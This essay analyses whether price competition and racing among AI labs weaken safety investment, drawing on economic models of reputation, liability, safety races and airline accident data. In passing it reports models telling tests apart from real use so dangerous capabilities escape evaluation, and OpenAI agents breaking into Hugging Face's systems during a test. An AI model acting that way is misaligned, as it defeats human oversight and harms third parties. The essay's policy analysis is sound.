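Even in a price war, a lab pays most attention to the customers it might win or lose. It has little reason to spend money on safety if those customers are developers looking for the cheapest tokens, and more reason if they are banks that ask for security tests.

*Product safety, contracts, and liability* (Hua and Spier, 2020) applies the same idea to accidents. In its model, some customers have accidents more often than others but may also benefit more from the product. If the accident-prone customers gain least overall, the firm has to persuade them to buy, so it accepts liability in its contracts and invests efficiently in safety. If they gain most, they will buy anyway, so the firm disclaims liability and invests too little. Companies that let AI agents run most of their software probably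 have the most accidents and the most to gain, which would put them in the second case.

### Why a good reputation needs a profit margin

Buyers often learn how safe a product is only after they have bought it. In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked when a firm in such a market would keep its promises if no court enforced them. A firm that secretly cuts quality saves money until its customers find out and leave. They conclude that a firm will keep its promises only if the future profits it would lose by cutting quality are worth more than the savings. This generally requires a price above the perfectly competitive one.

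The careful lab sells a billion units a year. Each unit costs it $4.80 in full, and skimping on safety would save it $0.70 a unit. If all customers would leave once they discovered the skimping, the lab needs a profit of $0.70 × ((1 + r)^T − 1) a unit to remove its financial incentive to skimp, where T is the number of years before customers find out and r is the yearly rate at which the lab discounts future profits.

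| Years until customers find out | Profit needed per unit, 10% discount rate | Profit needed per unit, 30% discount rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.07 | $0.21 |
| 2 | $0.15 | $0.48 |
| 5 | $0.43 | $1.90 |
| 10 | $1.12 | $8.95 |

At a price of $4.80, the lab covers all its safety costs but makes no profit, so it has no profit to lose if customers discover that it skimped on safety. To remove the incentive to skimp, the lab needs to charge $4.87 if customers would find out within a year, and $5.92 if they would take ten years. If they would never find out, no price is high enough. A higher discount rate could describe a lab that expects to lose its customers to a rival's next model.

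The table treats training as a cost the lab could avoid by closing. A lab that has already spent money on a model also has something to lose, because a scandal would destroy the sales that were meant to recoup that money. Klein and Leffler point out that this gives firms a reason to invest in assets that are worthless outside the business, such as a brand, and customers a reason to trust firms that advertise. A model that earns most of its money in six months provides this assurance only briefly.

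In 1983 the economist Carl Shapiro argued that high profits persist despite competition because new firms must first earn a reputation. Customers don't yet trust a newcomer, so it must sell a good product below cost and recover the loss through the premium it charges later. In his model, the longer buyers take to learn about quality, the higher this premium must be. A newcomer's low price can therefore be an investment in a reputation for safety, and predatory-pricing law mostly allows newcomers to price this way.

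Concern for reputation encourages safety only if customers can tell which firm failed. Anthropic has warned investors that an incident at any lab could hurt the whole industry. If so, a careless lab would lose less than the table assumes.

### When does competition matter?

For safety measures with a per-use cost, competition makes no difference if buyers know exactly how much harm to expect or the firm has to pay for all of it. Any firm then gains by adding a safeguard that costs less than the harm it prevents. For example, if a monitor costs $0.20 a unit and prevents $0.50 of harm to buyers, informed buyers would pay up to $0.50 more for the product, so a monopolist and a small competitor would both install it. The number of competitors would still matter for fixed safety costs, which are lower per unit for a bigger firm. *Market Structure, Liability, and Product Safety* (Daughety and Reinganum,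 2016) surveys how models of imperfect competition apply to product liability.

Chen and Hua (2017), in *Competition, Product Safety, and Product Liability*, study a market where neither condition holds. Several firms sell products that suit different customers, and each has a reason to invest in safety to protect its reputation. When the products become more alike, competition thins the firms' margins and so reduces the gain from keeping a good reputation, which is the mechanism in the table above.

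Making firms pay for the harm they cause would give them more reason to invest in safety, but full compensation could make their customers less careful. A company that could recover every loss from its AI supplier might let an agent delete files without a backup. Chen and Hua therefore find that partial liability, combined with concern for reputation, can motivate firms to invest. The right amount of liability doesn't necessarily rise with the number of competitors, because more competitors also change how much a firm can gain by skimping on safety.

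Chen and Hua's results suggest that as AI models become easier to swap for one another, labs will gain less from a reputation for safety, and the law will have to provide more of the incentive to make models safe. Models still differ enough that some customers pay a large premium, as spending on Vercel shows. Chen and Hua's economic model only covers harm to consumers, though, so it doesn't show what happens when a product harms someone else.

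### Tsoy's model of an AI provider and its customers

In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) studies how much companies would invest in AI safety if profit were their only motive. In his main model, one provider sells access to an AI model to several competing firms. For example, travel agencies might use it to answer customers' questions. If one agency's chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about a cancellation, the agency suffers the damage to its reputation or pays the fine, while the provider loses nothing directly.

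The companies make their decisions in four steps:

1. The provider decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the access fee.
3. Each firm decides how much of its own money to invest in making the model safer for its purposes.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

At each step, the companies take earlier decisions as given and try to maximise their profits. The provider can therefore predict how its investment will affect the fees, although it can't bargain over them until after it has invested.

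Tsoy measures safety investment by the amount of data used for safety training. A firm's cost per unit is:

*c = a + b / (k + n^ρ)^β*

Here *a* is the cost that would remain with perfect safety training, including the cost of accidents that no training could prevent. The rest is the cost of avoidable accidents, which depends on how costly they are (*b*), how much safety data the firm (*k*) and the provider (*n*) have, and how quickly more data reduces accidents (*β*). If *β* is 0.5, four times as much data halves the avoidable cost. The exponent *ρ* is between 0 and 1 because the provider's data is less relevant to each firm's work. If *ρ* is 0.5, 10,000 of the provider's data points help a firm as much as 100 of its own.

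#### What the customer firms invest

Each firm adds data until the next data point costs more than it saves. If a data point costs it *λ*, it aims for a total of (*βbA/λ*)^(1/(1+*β*)), counting what the provider has already supplied. The quantity *A* measures how much profit the firm loses when its cost per unit rises:

*A = 2(2 + γ(m − 2))Mq / [(2 − γ)(2 + γ(m − 1))]*, where *q = (1 − a − w) / (2 + γ(m − 1))*

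There are *m* firms, *M* is the size of the market, *w* is the inference cost per unit and *q* is roughly how much each firm sells per consumer. Substitutability, *γ*, runs from 0 for products that don't compete to 1 for identical ones. The table uses *γ* = 0.5 and compares *A* with the value that would maximize the industry's total profit and the value that would maximize market welfare, which is profit plus the benefit to consumers. All figures are in units of *M*(1 − *a* − *w*).

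| | Two firms | Five firms |
|---|---|---|
| *A*, which drives each firm's investment | 0.427 | 0.292 |
| Level best for industry profit | 0.320 | 0.125 |
| Level best for market welfare | 0.560 | 0.3125 |

When there are more competitors, each firm sells less, so it gains less from a saving on every unit and invests less in safety. If *β* is 0.5, each firm in a market of five aims for about 22% less safety data than each firm in a market of two, which makes the avoidable accident cost per unit about 14% higher. The five firms together also sell 56% more, so the total avoidable accident cost is about 77% higher, although consumers benefit from the extra sales.

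Yet each firm invests more than would maximize the industry's total profit, and the gap grows with competition. A safer model lowers a firm's costs and lets it take sales from its competitors. The firm gains from those sales, but the industry as a whole does not, because other firms lose them. With two firms, *A* is a third above the level that maximizes industry profit, and with five it is more than twice that level.

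Tsoy concludes that competition between the customer firms generally leads to more safety investment, which is true compared with what the firms would choose if they coordinated to maximise their joint profit. But adding competitors doesn't necessarily make each firm's product safer, and in this example it makes each one less safe. Investment is also below the best level for market welfare with either two or five firms. At this substitutability, it would exceed that level only with eight or more.

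With two firms, making their products more alike first lowers *A*, from 0.5 when the products don't compete to about 0.42 at a substitutability of two-thirds, then raises it to 0.44 when the products are identical. Strong competition can therefore restore some of the lost incentive, though not all of it in this example.

#### Why the provider may invest too little

A provider's safety work helps every firm that uses its model, but the provider receives only part of the benefit. Suppose a safety programme would cost the provider $3 million and save each of five firms $1 million. If bargaining gives the provider half of each firm's saving, it would earn $2.5 million, less than the programme costs, so it doesn't run the programme even though the total saving would be $5 million. The firms would be better off paying the provider enough to run it, but each bargains separately and has no reason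 to pay for a benefit to its competitors.

With equal bargaining power and a *ρ* of 0.5, the provider invests only a quarter of what would be best for the industry, even under the more favourable kind of fee. This result applies when the firms also do some safety training of their own. They make up the difference, so the final products are just as safe, but the industry pays more. The shortfall matters more for safety work that the firms can't do themselves. A travel agency, for example, can train a chatbot not to give legal advice, but it can hardly investigate whether the underlying model behaves differently during tests.

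The provider invests more under subscription fees than under per-token fees. A per-token fee raises the firm's cost of every sale, so the firm produces less and loses market share to its competitors. In the example, each dollar the provider collects in per-token fees costs the firm about $1.07 when there are two firms and $1.17 when there are five. A dollar of subscription fees costs the firm only a dollar, so the provider can collect more of the value that safety creates. Under the same assumptions as before, per-token fees reduce the provider's investment by 12% with two firms and 27% with five.

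The subscriptions in Tsoy's model differ from the flat-rate plans that labs sell to individuals. A subscribing firm pays a fixed sum plus the inference cost of everything it uses, so extra use never causes the provider a loss. A large business contract with a fixed annual fee and a low price per token would be closer to the model.

#### What happens with several providers?

Tsoy's main model has no price competition between AI labs. In an appendix, Tsoy sketches a version with several providers, in which competition reduces fees but leaves safety investment unchanged.

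Suppose using a provider's model is worth $10 million a year to a firm, and the two split this equally, so the provider gets a fee of $5 million. Extra safety training that is worth $1 million to the firm would raise the fee to $5.5 million. Now suppose a competing provider offers the firm a deal worth $6 million. The first provider and the firm have only $4 million left to split, so the fee falls to $2 million. The same safety training would raise it to $2.5 million, so the provider still gains $0.5 million.

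This result holds only if switching providers is difficult. Otherwise, Tsoy notes, providers would undercut each other until serving customers earned them nothing, and all but one would leave the market. He suggests that customers might have built their systems around one model, or that competitors might lack the computing power to serve them. Both are plausible in AI, although many companies already divide their work between OpenAI and Anthropic.

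The result also assumes that the provider can afford the investment. Tsoy counts the provider's inference and safety costs but leaves out the cost of training the model. If the fee fell from $5 million to $2 million, a real lab might be unable to pay for its next model, and then its incentive to make the current one safer would not help much. The appendix is evidence that lower prices needn't weaken the reward for safety, but it doesn't show that labs could still pay for safety work.

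In Tsoy's model, a firm that uses an open AI model gets no safety investment from a provider and has to rely on its own, so total investment is generally lower. A price war that drove customers to open models could therefore make products less safe even if no lab cut its safety budget.

#### What the model leaves out

Tsoy considers only relatively minor errors that become rarer as training data grows, and explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. He also assumes that the customer firms are alike, that accidents cost them little compared with their profits, and that AI isn't so useful that it lets one firm drive out the others.

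His main measure of welfare leaves out direct harm to consumers from accidents, except for what the firms lose through fines or a damaged reputation. Another appendix adds this harm. If each dollar of avoidable accident costs to the firms came with a dollar of harm to consumers, the best level in the table would rise from 0.560 to 0.960 with two firms and from 0.3125 to 0.5625 with five. Again taking *β* as 0.5, the firms would invest about 42% too little with two firms and 35% too little with five, whereas they come fairly close to the best level when this harm is left out. Harm to outsiders would have a similar effect if it also grew with sales.

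Safety training can't prevent all harm. Safer models lower costs, which increases sales and, with them, the harm that training can't prevent. Tsoy therefore finds that counting harm to consumers doesn't always justify more investment in safety.

### Newcomers under less scrutiny

Labs don't all face the same pressure to be safe. *Safety vs. Performance* (Jagadeesan, Jordan and Steinhardt, 2024) argues that an established company risks more damage to its reputation than a newcomer does. More people use its model, so the public is more likely to discover its failures. Some rules also apply only to models trained with a great deal of computing power.

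In the theoretical model, each company has a set of training examples and decides how many to label with the most useful answer and how many with the safest one. It maximises performance without exceeding a limit on unsafe behaviour, and the established company's limit is stricter. Since the most useful answer and the safest one sometimes differ, the stricter limit makes the established company's AI model less useful.

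A newcomer can therefore match the established company's performance with less data. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that this holds even if the established company has unlimited data. But if the established company has little data, the newcomer needs about as much. In a middle range, a tenfold increase in the established company's data raises the newcomer's requirement by less than sixfold, based on a published estimate of how language models improve with data. Beyond that range, further increases in the established company's data hardly raise the requirement.

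The newcomer's advantage shrinks quickly as the two safety limits get closer. Under the same estimate, if the difference between them is halved, the newcomer needs roughly eight to fifteen times as much data. The advantage also shrinks if safety and usefulness go together, because the established company then gives up less performance to be safe.

Easier entry keeps prices down and makes predatory pricing less likely to be profitable. But in this economic model, the newcomer enters the market partly because it can be less safe, so the competition that lowers prices also moves some customers to less safe AI models.

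The model doesn't include prices, and neither company can choose to be safer than its limit requires. It therefore can't show whether the established lab would cut its safety spending in response. Its linear statistics also greatly simplify how labs train real AI models. Still, the mechanism is plausible for any small supplier whose failures attract little attention.

### Will customers refuse unsafe models?

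The most prominent case for leaving safety to the market comes from Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive. In a September 15 post, Zuckerberg (2026) wrote that people "won't want to use agents that are misaligned with them" and that any lab that neglects alignment will fall behind. He was responding to calls from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others for labs to pace their development, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). David Sacks, who advises the White House on technology, had made a similar argument two days earlier. He wrote that the market already punishes models that behave unpredictably, and that labs therefore have a business reason to trade some power for reliability (quoted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff*, 2026).

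The French technology site Clubic summarised Zuckerberg as claiming that consumers will never buy a dangerous product. His actual claim is narrower, because an agent can do exactly what its user wants and still endanger everyone else.

The argument is strongest for harm that customers suffer and can see, such as a deleted database. Zuckerberg says Meta delayed its Muse agent for several months to work on safety and security. If that is accurate, a lab gave up early sales for safety without a rule requiring it. Tsoy's model also supports this part of the argument, since the provider invests in safety only because its customers will pay for it. But in the model, the provider may collect too little of the benefit to invest as much as customers would want.

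Customers have much more trouble judging how often a model causes harm when the harm is rare. Suppose one model causes a serious incident once in 10 million tasks and another once in 20 million. A company that runs 100,000 tasks a year would expect to wait a century for an incident with the worse model, so it can't judge from its own experience which to buy. A thousand such companies would together have about ten incidents a year with the worse model and five with the better one. If they published their incidents, the difference could become clear within a few years, but many would prefer not to publish them.

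Testing doesn't fully solve this. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find that reliable testing before release has become harder because models more often distinguish a test from real use. They warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected, and that evidence about AI's risks emerges slowly. Customers may take many years to discover that a model is unsafe. By Klein and Leffler's reasoning, the profit needed to keep a lab honest could then exceed what a competitive market allows.

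When the harm falls on people other than the customer, customer demand can work against safety. Someone who asks for help breaking into a company's network will see a refusal as a defect. Ordinary customers may also prefer a lab that removes a safeguard if that safeguard slows the model or makes it refuse harmless requests.

Early motoring shows how much harm a product can do to people other than its buyers. Cars killed more than 7,000 people in Britain in 1934, when barely a tenth of households owned one, and about 70% of the dead were pedestrians and cyclists, according to Crooked Timber's *The red flag (not that one)* (2026). Buyers had good reason to want a car that protected them, but much less reason to pay for one that was safer for pedestrians.

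The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is harder to classify. OpenAI's agents broke into the company's systems during a test, so no customer had bought the behaviour that caused the harm. Sacks argues that the attack will still lead customers to demand more predictable models. This is reasonable, because an agent that attacks a stranger might also disobey its owner. Neither he nor Zuckerberg gives figures on customers who left a lab over safety. Sacks's argument also doesn't apply to dangerous abilities that don't make a model less reliable for ordinary users.

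Zuckerberg's second argument is that labs face significant liability when their models cause harm. Liability could cover harm to outsiders as well as customers, and it doesn't depend on what buyers know. But victims must discover the harm and prove who caused it, which can take a long time. Meta, for example, agreed to a multibillion-dollar settlement in August over claims that it had built Facebook and Instagram to get children hooked, according to TechCentral.ie's *Meta chief pushes back on AI slowdown calls*. Those services kept their huge audiences in the meantime, so if the claims were right, neither users' choices nor the threat of lawsuits prevented the harm.

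Tsoy's appendix on liability adds two qualifications. The split of an existing liability between the provider and its customers affects only the fee, because the provider passes its share on to them. New liability raises safety investment if better training can prevent most of the accidents. If it can't, the extra cost mainly reduces profits, and investment may fall.

A lab also can't pay more in compensation than it is worth. If a lab is worth $100 billion and an accident would do $1 trillion of damage, its owners could lose at most a tenth of the cost of the damage. A price war that halved the lab's value would reduce that share to a twentieth.

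## What changes when labs race to be first?

Several firms can profit at once in an ordinary product market, but in a race most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first, and a disaster at one lab can ruin all of them, including the careful ones. The prize is usually thought to be artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI that can do most mental work at least as well as people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues that we should assume AI lab leaders believe that winning this race amounts to deciding humanity's future. If so, a few months' lead could matter more to them than substantial ordinary profit.

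Economists study races between labs with race models, in which firms divide their resources between being first and being safe. An early example is *Racing to the Precipice* (2016) by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which each team decides once how much safety to give up for speed. The race models described here leave out the price of using an AI model, but pricing rules can still affect a race by changing how many labs compete, how much money each has, and how much the winner can expect to charge.

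### A small race, worked through

In a hypothetical race, each of *n* labs has a fixed budget and puts a share *x* of it into speed and the rest into safety. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all the labs' spending on speed, so a lab that spends twice as much on speed as its only rival wins two times in three. The win is safe with probability 1 − *x*, and an unsafe win is worth nothing.

If the other labs' speed shares add up to *X*, a lab's chance of a safe win is:

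*x(1 − x) / (x + X)*

Spending more on speed makes the lab more likely to win but makes the win less likely to be safe. The lab does best where these two effects balance, which is where the derivative of the expression is zero:

*(1 − 2x)(x + X) = x(1 − x)*

Because the labs are identical, they all choose the same share, so *X = (n − 1)x*. Substituting this and dividing by *x* gives *n(1 − 2x) = 1 − x*, and therefore:

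*x = (n − 1) / (2n − 1)*

This is a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no lab gains by departing alone.

| Number of labs | Share spent on speed | Share spent on safety | Each lab's chance of a safe win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 67% | 33% |
| 3 | 40% | 60% | 20% |
| 5 | 44% | 56% | 11% |
| 10 | 47% | 53% | 5% |

The first rival reduces a lab's investment in safety the most. A lab with no rivals would win however slowly it worked, so it could put nearly all its resources into safety. One rival would lower the share going to safety to 67%, and adding more rivals would never lower it below 50%.

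These shares understate the effect if labs keep their safety research to themselves. If two labs split an industry budget of $10 billion, each spends $3.3 billion on safety. If five labs split it, each spends $1.1 billion, so the winner's model has a third as much safety work behind it.

Both labs in a two-lab race would be better off if they slowed down together. If each put 5% into speed, each would have a 47.5% chance of a safe win instead of 33%. But if only one lab kept to 5%, the other would do best by putting 18% into speed, which would give it a 64% chance of a safe win. Against a racing rival, it would put in 33%, so one lab's restraint does slow the other somewhat, but the restrained lab would usually lose.

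### Why labs might race at a loss

So far, only the winner loses from a disaster, because it forfeits its prize. Now assume that every lab, whether or not it took part in the race, also loses an amount equal to the prize. The same steps give *x = (n − 1) / (3n − 1)*. The labs are more careful than before. Each puts 20% into speed when there are two labs and 29% when there are five.

With more than three labs, however, each one expects to lose more than it gains. In a race between five, a lab has a 14% chance of a safe win and a 29% chance of suffering a disaster, whichever lab causes it. On average it loses 14% of the prize's value. Dropping out would be worse, because the lab would face nearly the same chance of disaster with no chance of winning.

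Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, find a similar threshold in a more developed model. Their firms also divide resources between speed, which improves the chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the risk of disaster but delays AGI. According to the paper's abstract, splitting a fixed pool of industry resources among more firms increases total speed and makes AGI more likely to end in disaster when it comes. Each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI until the number of firms passes a critical level, after which firms race even though they expect achieving it to do them more harm than good.

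The abstract gives no figure for the critical number of labs. In the illustration that number is three, but it depends on the assumed cost of a disaster. If that cost were half as large, the critical number would be four.

In an article from the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would affect a firm whether or not it was in the market, so the firm may as well take part and hope to win. This could help explain why some leaders of AI labs warn about the technology and call for regulation but keep building. Regulation would ease the pressure on them to keep up because it would bind their rivals too. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) also models a race that continues because the labs share the loss from ruin, and finds that the race stops only if each lab has to bear that loss itself.

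### Would richer labs be safer?

In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. It also lowers the risk of disaster when there are fewer than a critical number of firms, but raises the risk when there are more.

The illustration works the same way if it includes time. Assume that a lab spending its whole budget on speed would take ten years on average to reach AGI, and that labs discount the future at 10% a year. As before, the chance that a win is unsafe equals the share of the budget spent on speed. Giving every lab ten times the resources reduces that average from ten years to one.

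| Number of labs | Share spent on speed, original resources | Share spent on speed, ten times the resources |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 24% | 21% |
| 3 | 25% | 25% |
| 5 | 27% | 28% |

When two labs race, each gains on average. Extra resources bring that gain sooner and make it worth more, so a lab is less willing to accept a risky win now. When five labs race, each expects a loss, and extra resources bring that loss sooner, so a risky win looks better than waiting for a rival to cause a disaster.

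A price war that drained every lab's budget would have the opposite effect. Progress would slow with either two labs or five, but the risk would rise with two and fall slightly with five. These changes are small compared with the effect of the number of labs. If the price war instead drove three of the five well-funded labs out of business, the remaining two would reduce their speed share from 28% to 21%. So in a race, losing competitors could make the surviving labs more careful, even though predatory-pricing law tries to prevent such losses. This follows only if the survivors have no other rivals, and labs in other countries or developers of open models might well keep racing.

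### When does cheaper computing help?

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask how the price of computing power affects safety. Their labs don't have a fixed budget. Each buys as much computing power as it finds worthwhile and divides it between performance and safety:

*performance: p = B X<sub>p</sub><sup>β</sup>*

*safety: s = A X<sub>s</sub><sup>α</sup> p<sup>−θ</sup>*

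Here *X*<sub>p</sub> and *X*<sub>s</sub> are the computing power a lab uses for performance and safety, *A* and *B* measure how productive the lab is, and *α* and *β* measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more computing power. The exponent *θ* measures how much harder it is to make a more capable model safe. A lab's chance of winning is its share of all labs' total performance. The quantity *s* is the odds that the lab avoids causing a disaster, so if *s* is 9, its chance of avoiding one is 90%. A disaster cancels the prize and imposes a loss on every lab.

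Suppose a lab has a 90% chance of avoiding a disaster, and *α* and *β* are both 0.5. If it uses four times as much computing power for both safety and performance, its performance doubles. The effect on safety depends on *θ*. When *θ* is 0.5, the chance of avoiding a disaster rises to 93%. When *θ* is 2, it falls to 82%, because the extra safety work doesn't offset the added risk from a more capable model.

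This explains the paper's main result, which is that if two labs are identical, cheaper computing makes disaster less likely when *θ* is below *α/β* and more likely when *θ* is above it. In the example, *α/β* is 1.

No simple formula gives the labs' choices in this model, so Jensen and colleagues use a program that starts from a guess and repeatedly works out each lab's best response to the others until the choices settle. Because they check each claim only at a range of parameter values, the results are observations about the model's behaviour, not proofs.

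Nobody knows whether safety gets harder quickly as real labs' models improve. If it does, cheap chips would make the race more dangerous even though every lab could afford more safety research. Jensen and colleagues cite Bai and colleagues (2022), who found that helpful models and harmless models improve similarly as they get larger. That is mildly encouraging, but teaching a chatbot to refuse harmful requests may be much easier than keeping control of a very capable agent.

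#### Discounts for one lab

A cloud company can also subsidise computing power for only one lab. Jensen and colleagues point to Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI as an example. In their model, a large enough subsidy makes disaster very unlikely, because the other labs can no longer compete and the favoured lab can spend its computing power on safety rather than performance. This assumes that the prize is the same size however good the winning model is. A lab that also profited from having a better model would keep improving it.

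A smaller subsidy can make things worse, because the race continues and the lab that falls behind may give up safety to catch up. When safety gets much harder as performance improves, a moderate subsidy generally does more good if it goes to the more productive lab. Helping the weaker lab would narrow the gap between them and give both more reason to sacrifice safety. If *θ* is very high, giving no subsidy is better still.

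Subsidizing the more careful lab can also backfire, because a careless rival may respond by cutting its own safety work. The careful lab would give up less safety if the subsidy went to its rival instead. Jensen and colleagues find that helping the careful lab is reliably better only when its rival thinks safety is extremely easy and only the winner can cause a disaster. Jensen's summary of this work, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that changing prices alone isn't an especially promising way to improve safety.

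### Does the winner take everything?

The danger in these models depends heavily on how much a small lead improves a lab's odds of winning. In the first illustration, doubling a lab's spending on speed doubles its odds against a rival, and two labs each put 33% into speed. They would each put in 50% if doubling that spending quadrupled the odds, and 20% if it raised them by only 41%. *Information Hazards in Races for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* also finds that, under most assumptions, races where small leads matter more are at least as dangerous as races where they matter less.

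*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) tries to quantify the effects of this race. Its model covers the period from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab devotes a fixed 5% of its computing power to safety research and chooses how to split the rest between making its AI models more capable and serving customers. A slower lab has more time to learn about safety before its AI models become dangerous, but is also more likely to lose a commercial prize to its rivals.

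A lab accepts another month's delay only if the delay reduces the accumulated risk of catastrophe by at least:

*Nr + κ(N − 1)π*

*N* is the number of labs, *r* is the monthly discount rate, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. The contest sensitivity, *κ*, measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning. With three labs, a discount rate of 0.25%, a *κ* of 0.075 and a *π* of 0.5, the threshold for accepting a delay is a risk reduction of about 8.3% a month. If the labs set a common pace, the threshold would be 0.25% a month, because delaying together wouldn't change who wins.

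| Scenario | Computing power used to improve capabilities | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 11% | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 50% | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 95% | 81% |
| Three labs, lead half as decisive | 8% | 49% |
| Three labs, prize a quarter of the total stake | 8% | 49% |
| Three labs that set one pace together | 0.06% | 6% |

None of these figures is a forecast. The 75% comes from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan chose the value of *κ* that makes three racing labs use 50% of their computing power. When Gan lowers the assumed risk for three racing labs to 25%, the risk falls to about 4% if the labs set one pace together. The direction of the results is more credible than their size, but the direction still depends on the assumption that slower development is safer.

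The number of labs has a large effect partly because Gan assumes that each new lab brings its own computing power, whereas Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues divide a fixed pool among the labs. Gan also assumes that adding labs doesn't increase the industry's total risk if the pace stays the same. If each new lab instead adds a fixed amount of risk, each lab may devote less to capabilities as the number of labs grows. Total risk still rises in Gan's calibrated examples because more labs could cause a disaster.

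The two scenarios most relevant to pricing rules are a less decisive lead and a smaller prize. Gan notes that being first may not decide who leads if customers can switch to a later model. Winning is also worth less if labs expect to keep competing on price after the race. Rules that protect customers' ability to switch and stop a winner from locking out rivals could therefore slow the race. This is an inference, since Gan's model doesn't include prices, but it counts against the worry that thin margins leave labs too little money for safety.

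With Gan's value of *κ*, a four-month lead improves a lab's odds against a rival by about 35%. Four months is roughly the current gap between closed and open models. A lead that kept growing would improve the odds far more.

#### When labs can watch each other

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that share a market and, unlike labs in a one-off model, can respond to each other's choices. Each firm's profits rise as its own technology improves and fall as its rival's does. When the risk of disaster is low compared with the profit from improving, a firm keeps developing its technology whatever its rival does. When the risk is high, it prefers to stop only if its rival does too. If each firm can immediately see when the other stops, and both know that the other is rational, the race ends at a predictable point. If firms take too long to learn that a rival has stopped,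 both may continue until disaster strikes.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Disaster becomes possible once the leading AI system gets ahead of what safety research can handle. Of the two outcomes the model compares, racing and restraint, only racing is stable when the hazard is low. Either can last when the hazard is intermediate, and only restraint can last when it is high. Restraint is harder to sustain if firms can hide what their unreleased systems can do, because a cheating firm can build a bigger lead before its rival notices.

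Knowing more about rivals doesn't always improve safety. *Information Hazards* points out that labs may relax if they learn they are far apart, but may take less care over safety if they learn they are close.

Competition can also make labs too slow to release a model. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, find that a firm may wait for its rivals to deploy first to learn from their experience. When being first brings a large advantage, firms release too early instead, which is the more familiar problem and is more likely when their technologies are similar.

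### Where does the money for safety come from?

The first illustration gives each lab a fixed budget with only two uses, so a lab can spend more on safety only by spending less on speed. Real labs can also raise more money or take computing power away from customers. In one of Gan's experiments, a rule makes every lab raise safety research from 5% to 25% of its computing power. Three racing labs respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. The chance of catastrophe still falls, from 75% to about 54%, but the faster race undoes part of the benefit.

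No lab that needs revenue would go that far, and the labs in Gan's model do so only because they earn nothing from serving customers. When token prices are high, a lab that earns revenue from customers gives up a lot of income for every chip it moves from serving them to capability research. A price war reduces that lost income, so it could encourage labs to race even while it leaves them with less money.

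### Safety that helps a lab win

The simplest race models also assume that safety work does nothing to help a lab win. Allan Dafoe, a researcher in AI governance, has pointed out that competition rewards safety when it helps a lab win. He suggests using the word "safety" only for what remains once performance is accounted for, since competitors have reason to neglect that part.

In the first illustration, even a modest commercial benefit from safety spending raises the safety share considerably. If a dollar spent on safety improves a lab's chance of winning by one quarter as much as a dollar spent on speed, the safety share rises from 67% to 89% with two labs and from 56% to 74% with five. If it improves that chance by one third as much, two labs would put everything into safety.

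Competition can encourage labs to invest in safety when customers demand safe products. Jensen and colleagues allow for this with a low or negative *θ*, and give the example of self-driving cars, which few people would buy unless they were both capable and safe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* likewise expects fierce competition to produce considerable investment in preventing many kinds of accident, but not rare catastrophes. It argues that labs are neglecting the research needed to investigate and prevent those catastrophes.

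The illustration treats all safety work alike, but a real lab can favor some kinds over others. In a race, it has good reason to keep training its agents to follow instructions reliably and much less reason to study whether a future model might deceive its developers.

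## What did price competition do to safety in other industries?

Race models show how competition could make labs less careful, but their results depend on numbers that nobody has measured. Governments have deregulated prices in some other industries and fixed them in others, and researchers have counted the accidents, deaths and defects that followed. None of these industries is much like AI, so the useful question is why competition improved quality in some cases and worsened it in others.

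### Do more profitable airlines have fewer accidents?

Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied how accidents at 35 large US passenger airlines between 1957 and 1986 related to each airline's operating margin (the share of revenue left after operating expenses but before interest and tax). She used the previous year's margin because a crash can itself lower profits. She also controlled for each airline's flight length, experience, and foreign and Alaskan routes, and for conditions that affected every airline in a given year.

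An airline with a profit margin 7.6 percentage points higher had about 7.4% fewer accidents, or 3.17 per million departures instead of 3.42. This estimate is imprecise and falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. But the link became stronger and clearer when Rose compared each airline only with itself over time, which counts against the explanation that well-managed airlines are both more profitable and safer.

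The effect seems to come mostly from small airlines. Among those with fewer than 75,000 departures a year, the same difference in margin was associated with roughly 14–19% fewer accidents in Rose's more precise estimates, while the six largest airlines showed no clear effect. Accidents are too rare to establish that small and large airlines differ, so Rose also looked at incidents, which are hazards that don't end in serious injury or damage. At small airlines, each extra point of margin went with 4–8% fewer reported incidents. At large airlines, higher margins went with more reported incidents, which is hard to interpret because careful airlines may report more of their incidents.

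Rose suggests that large airlines can raise money more easily than small ones and that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airline safety, may watch them more closely. The leading AI labs can also raise money easily, but no regulator watches them as closely. If her results carry over at all, a price war should threaten safety spending first at labs with less funding.

A later study of 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007 suggests that higher profits don't always go with better safety. Madsen, a researcher at Brigham Young University, found that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past, according to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*. Each 10% gap between an airline's results and its profit goal was associated with a 7% lower chance of an accident.

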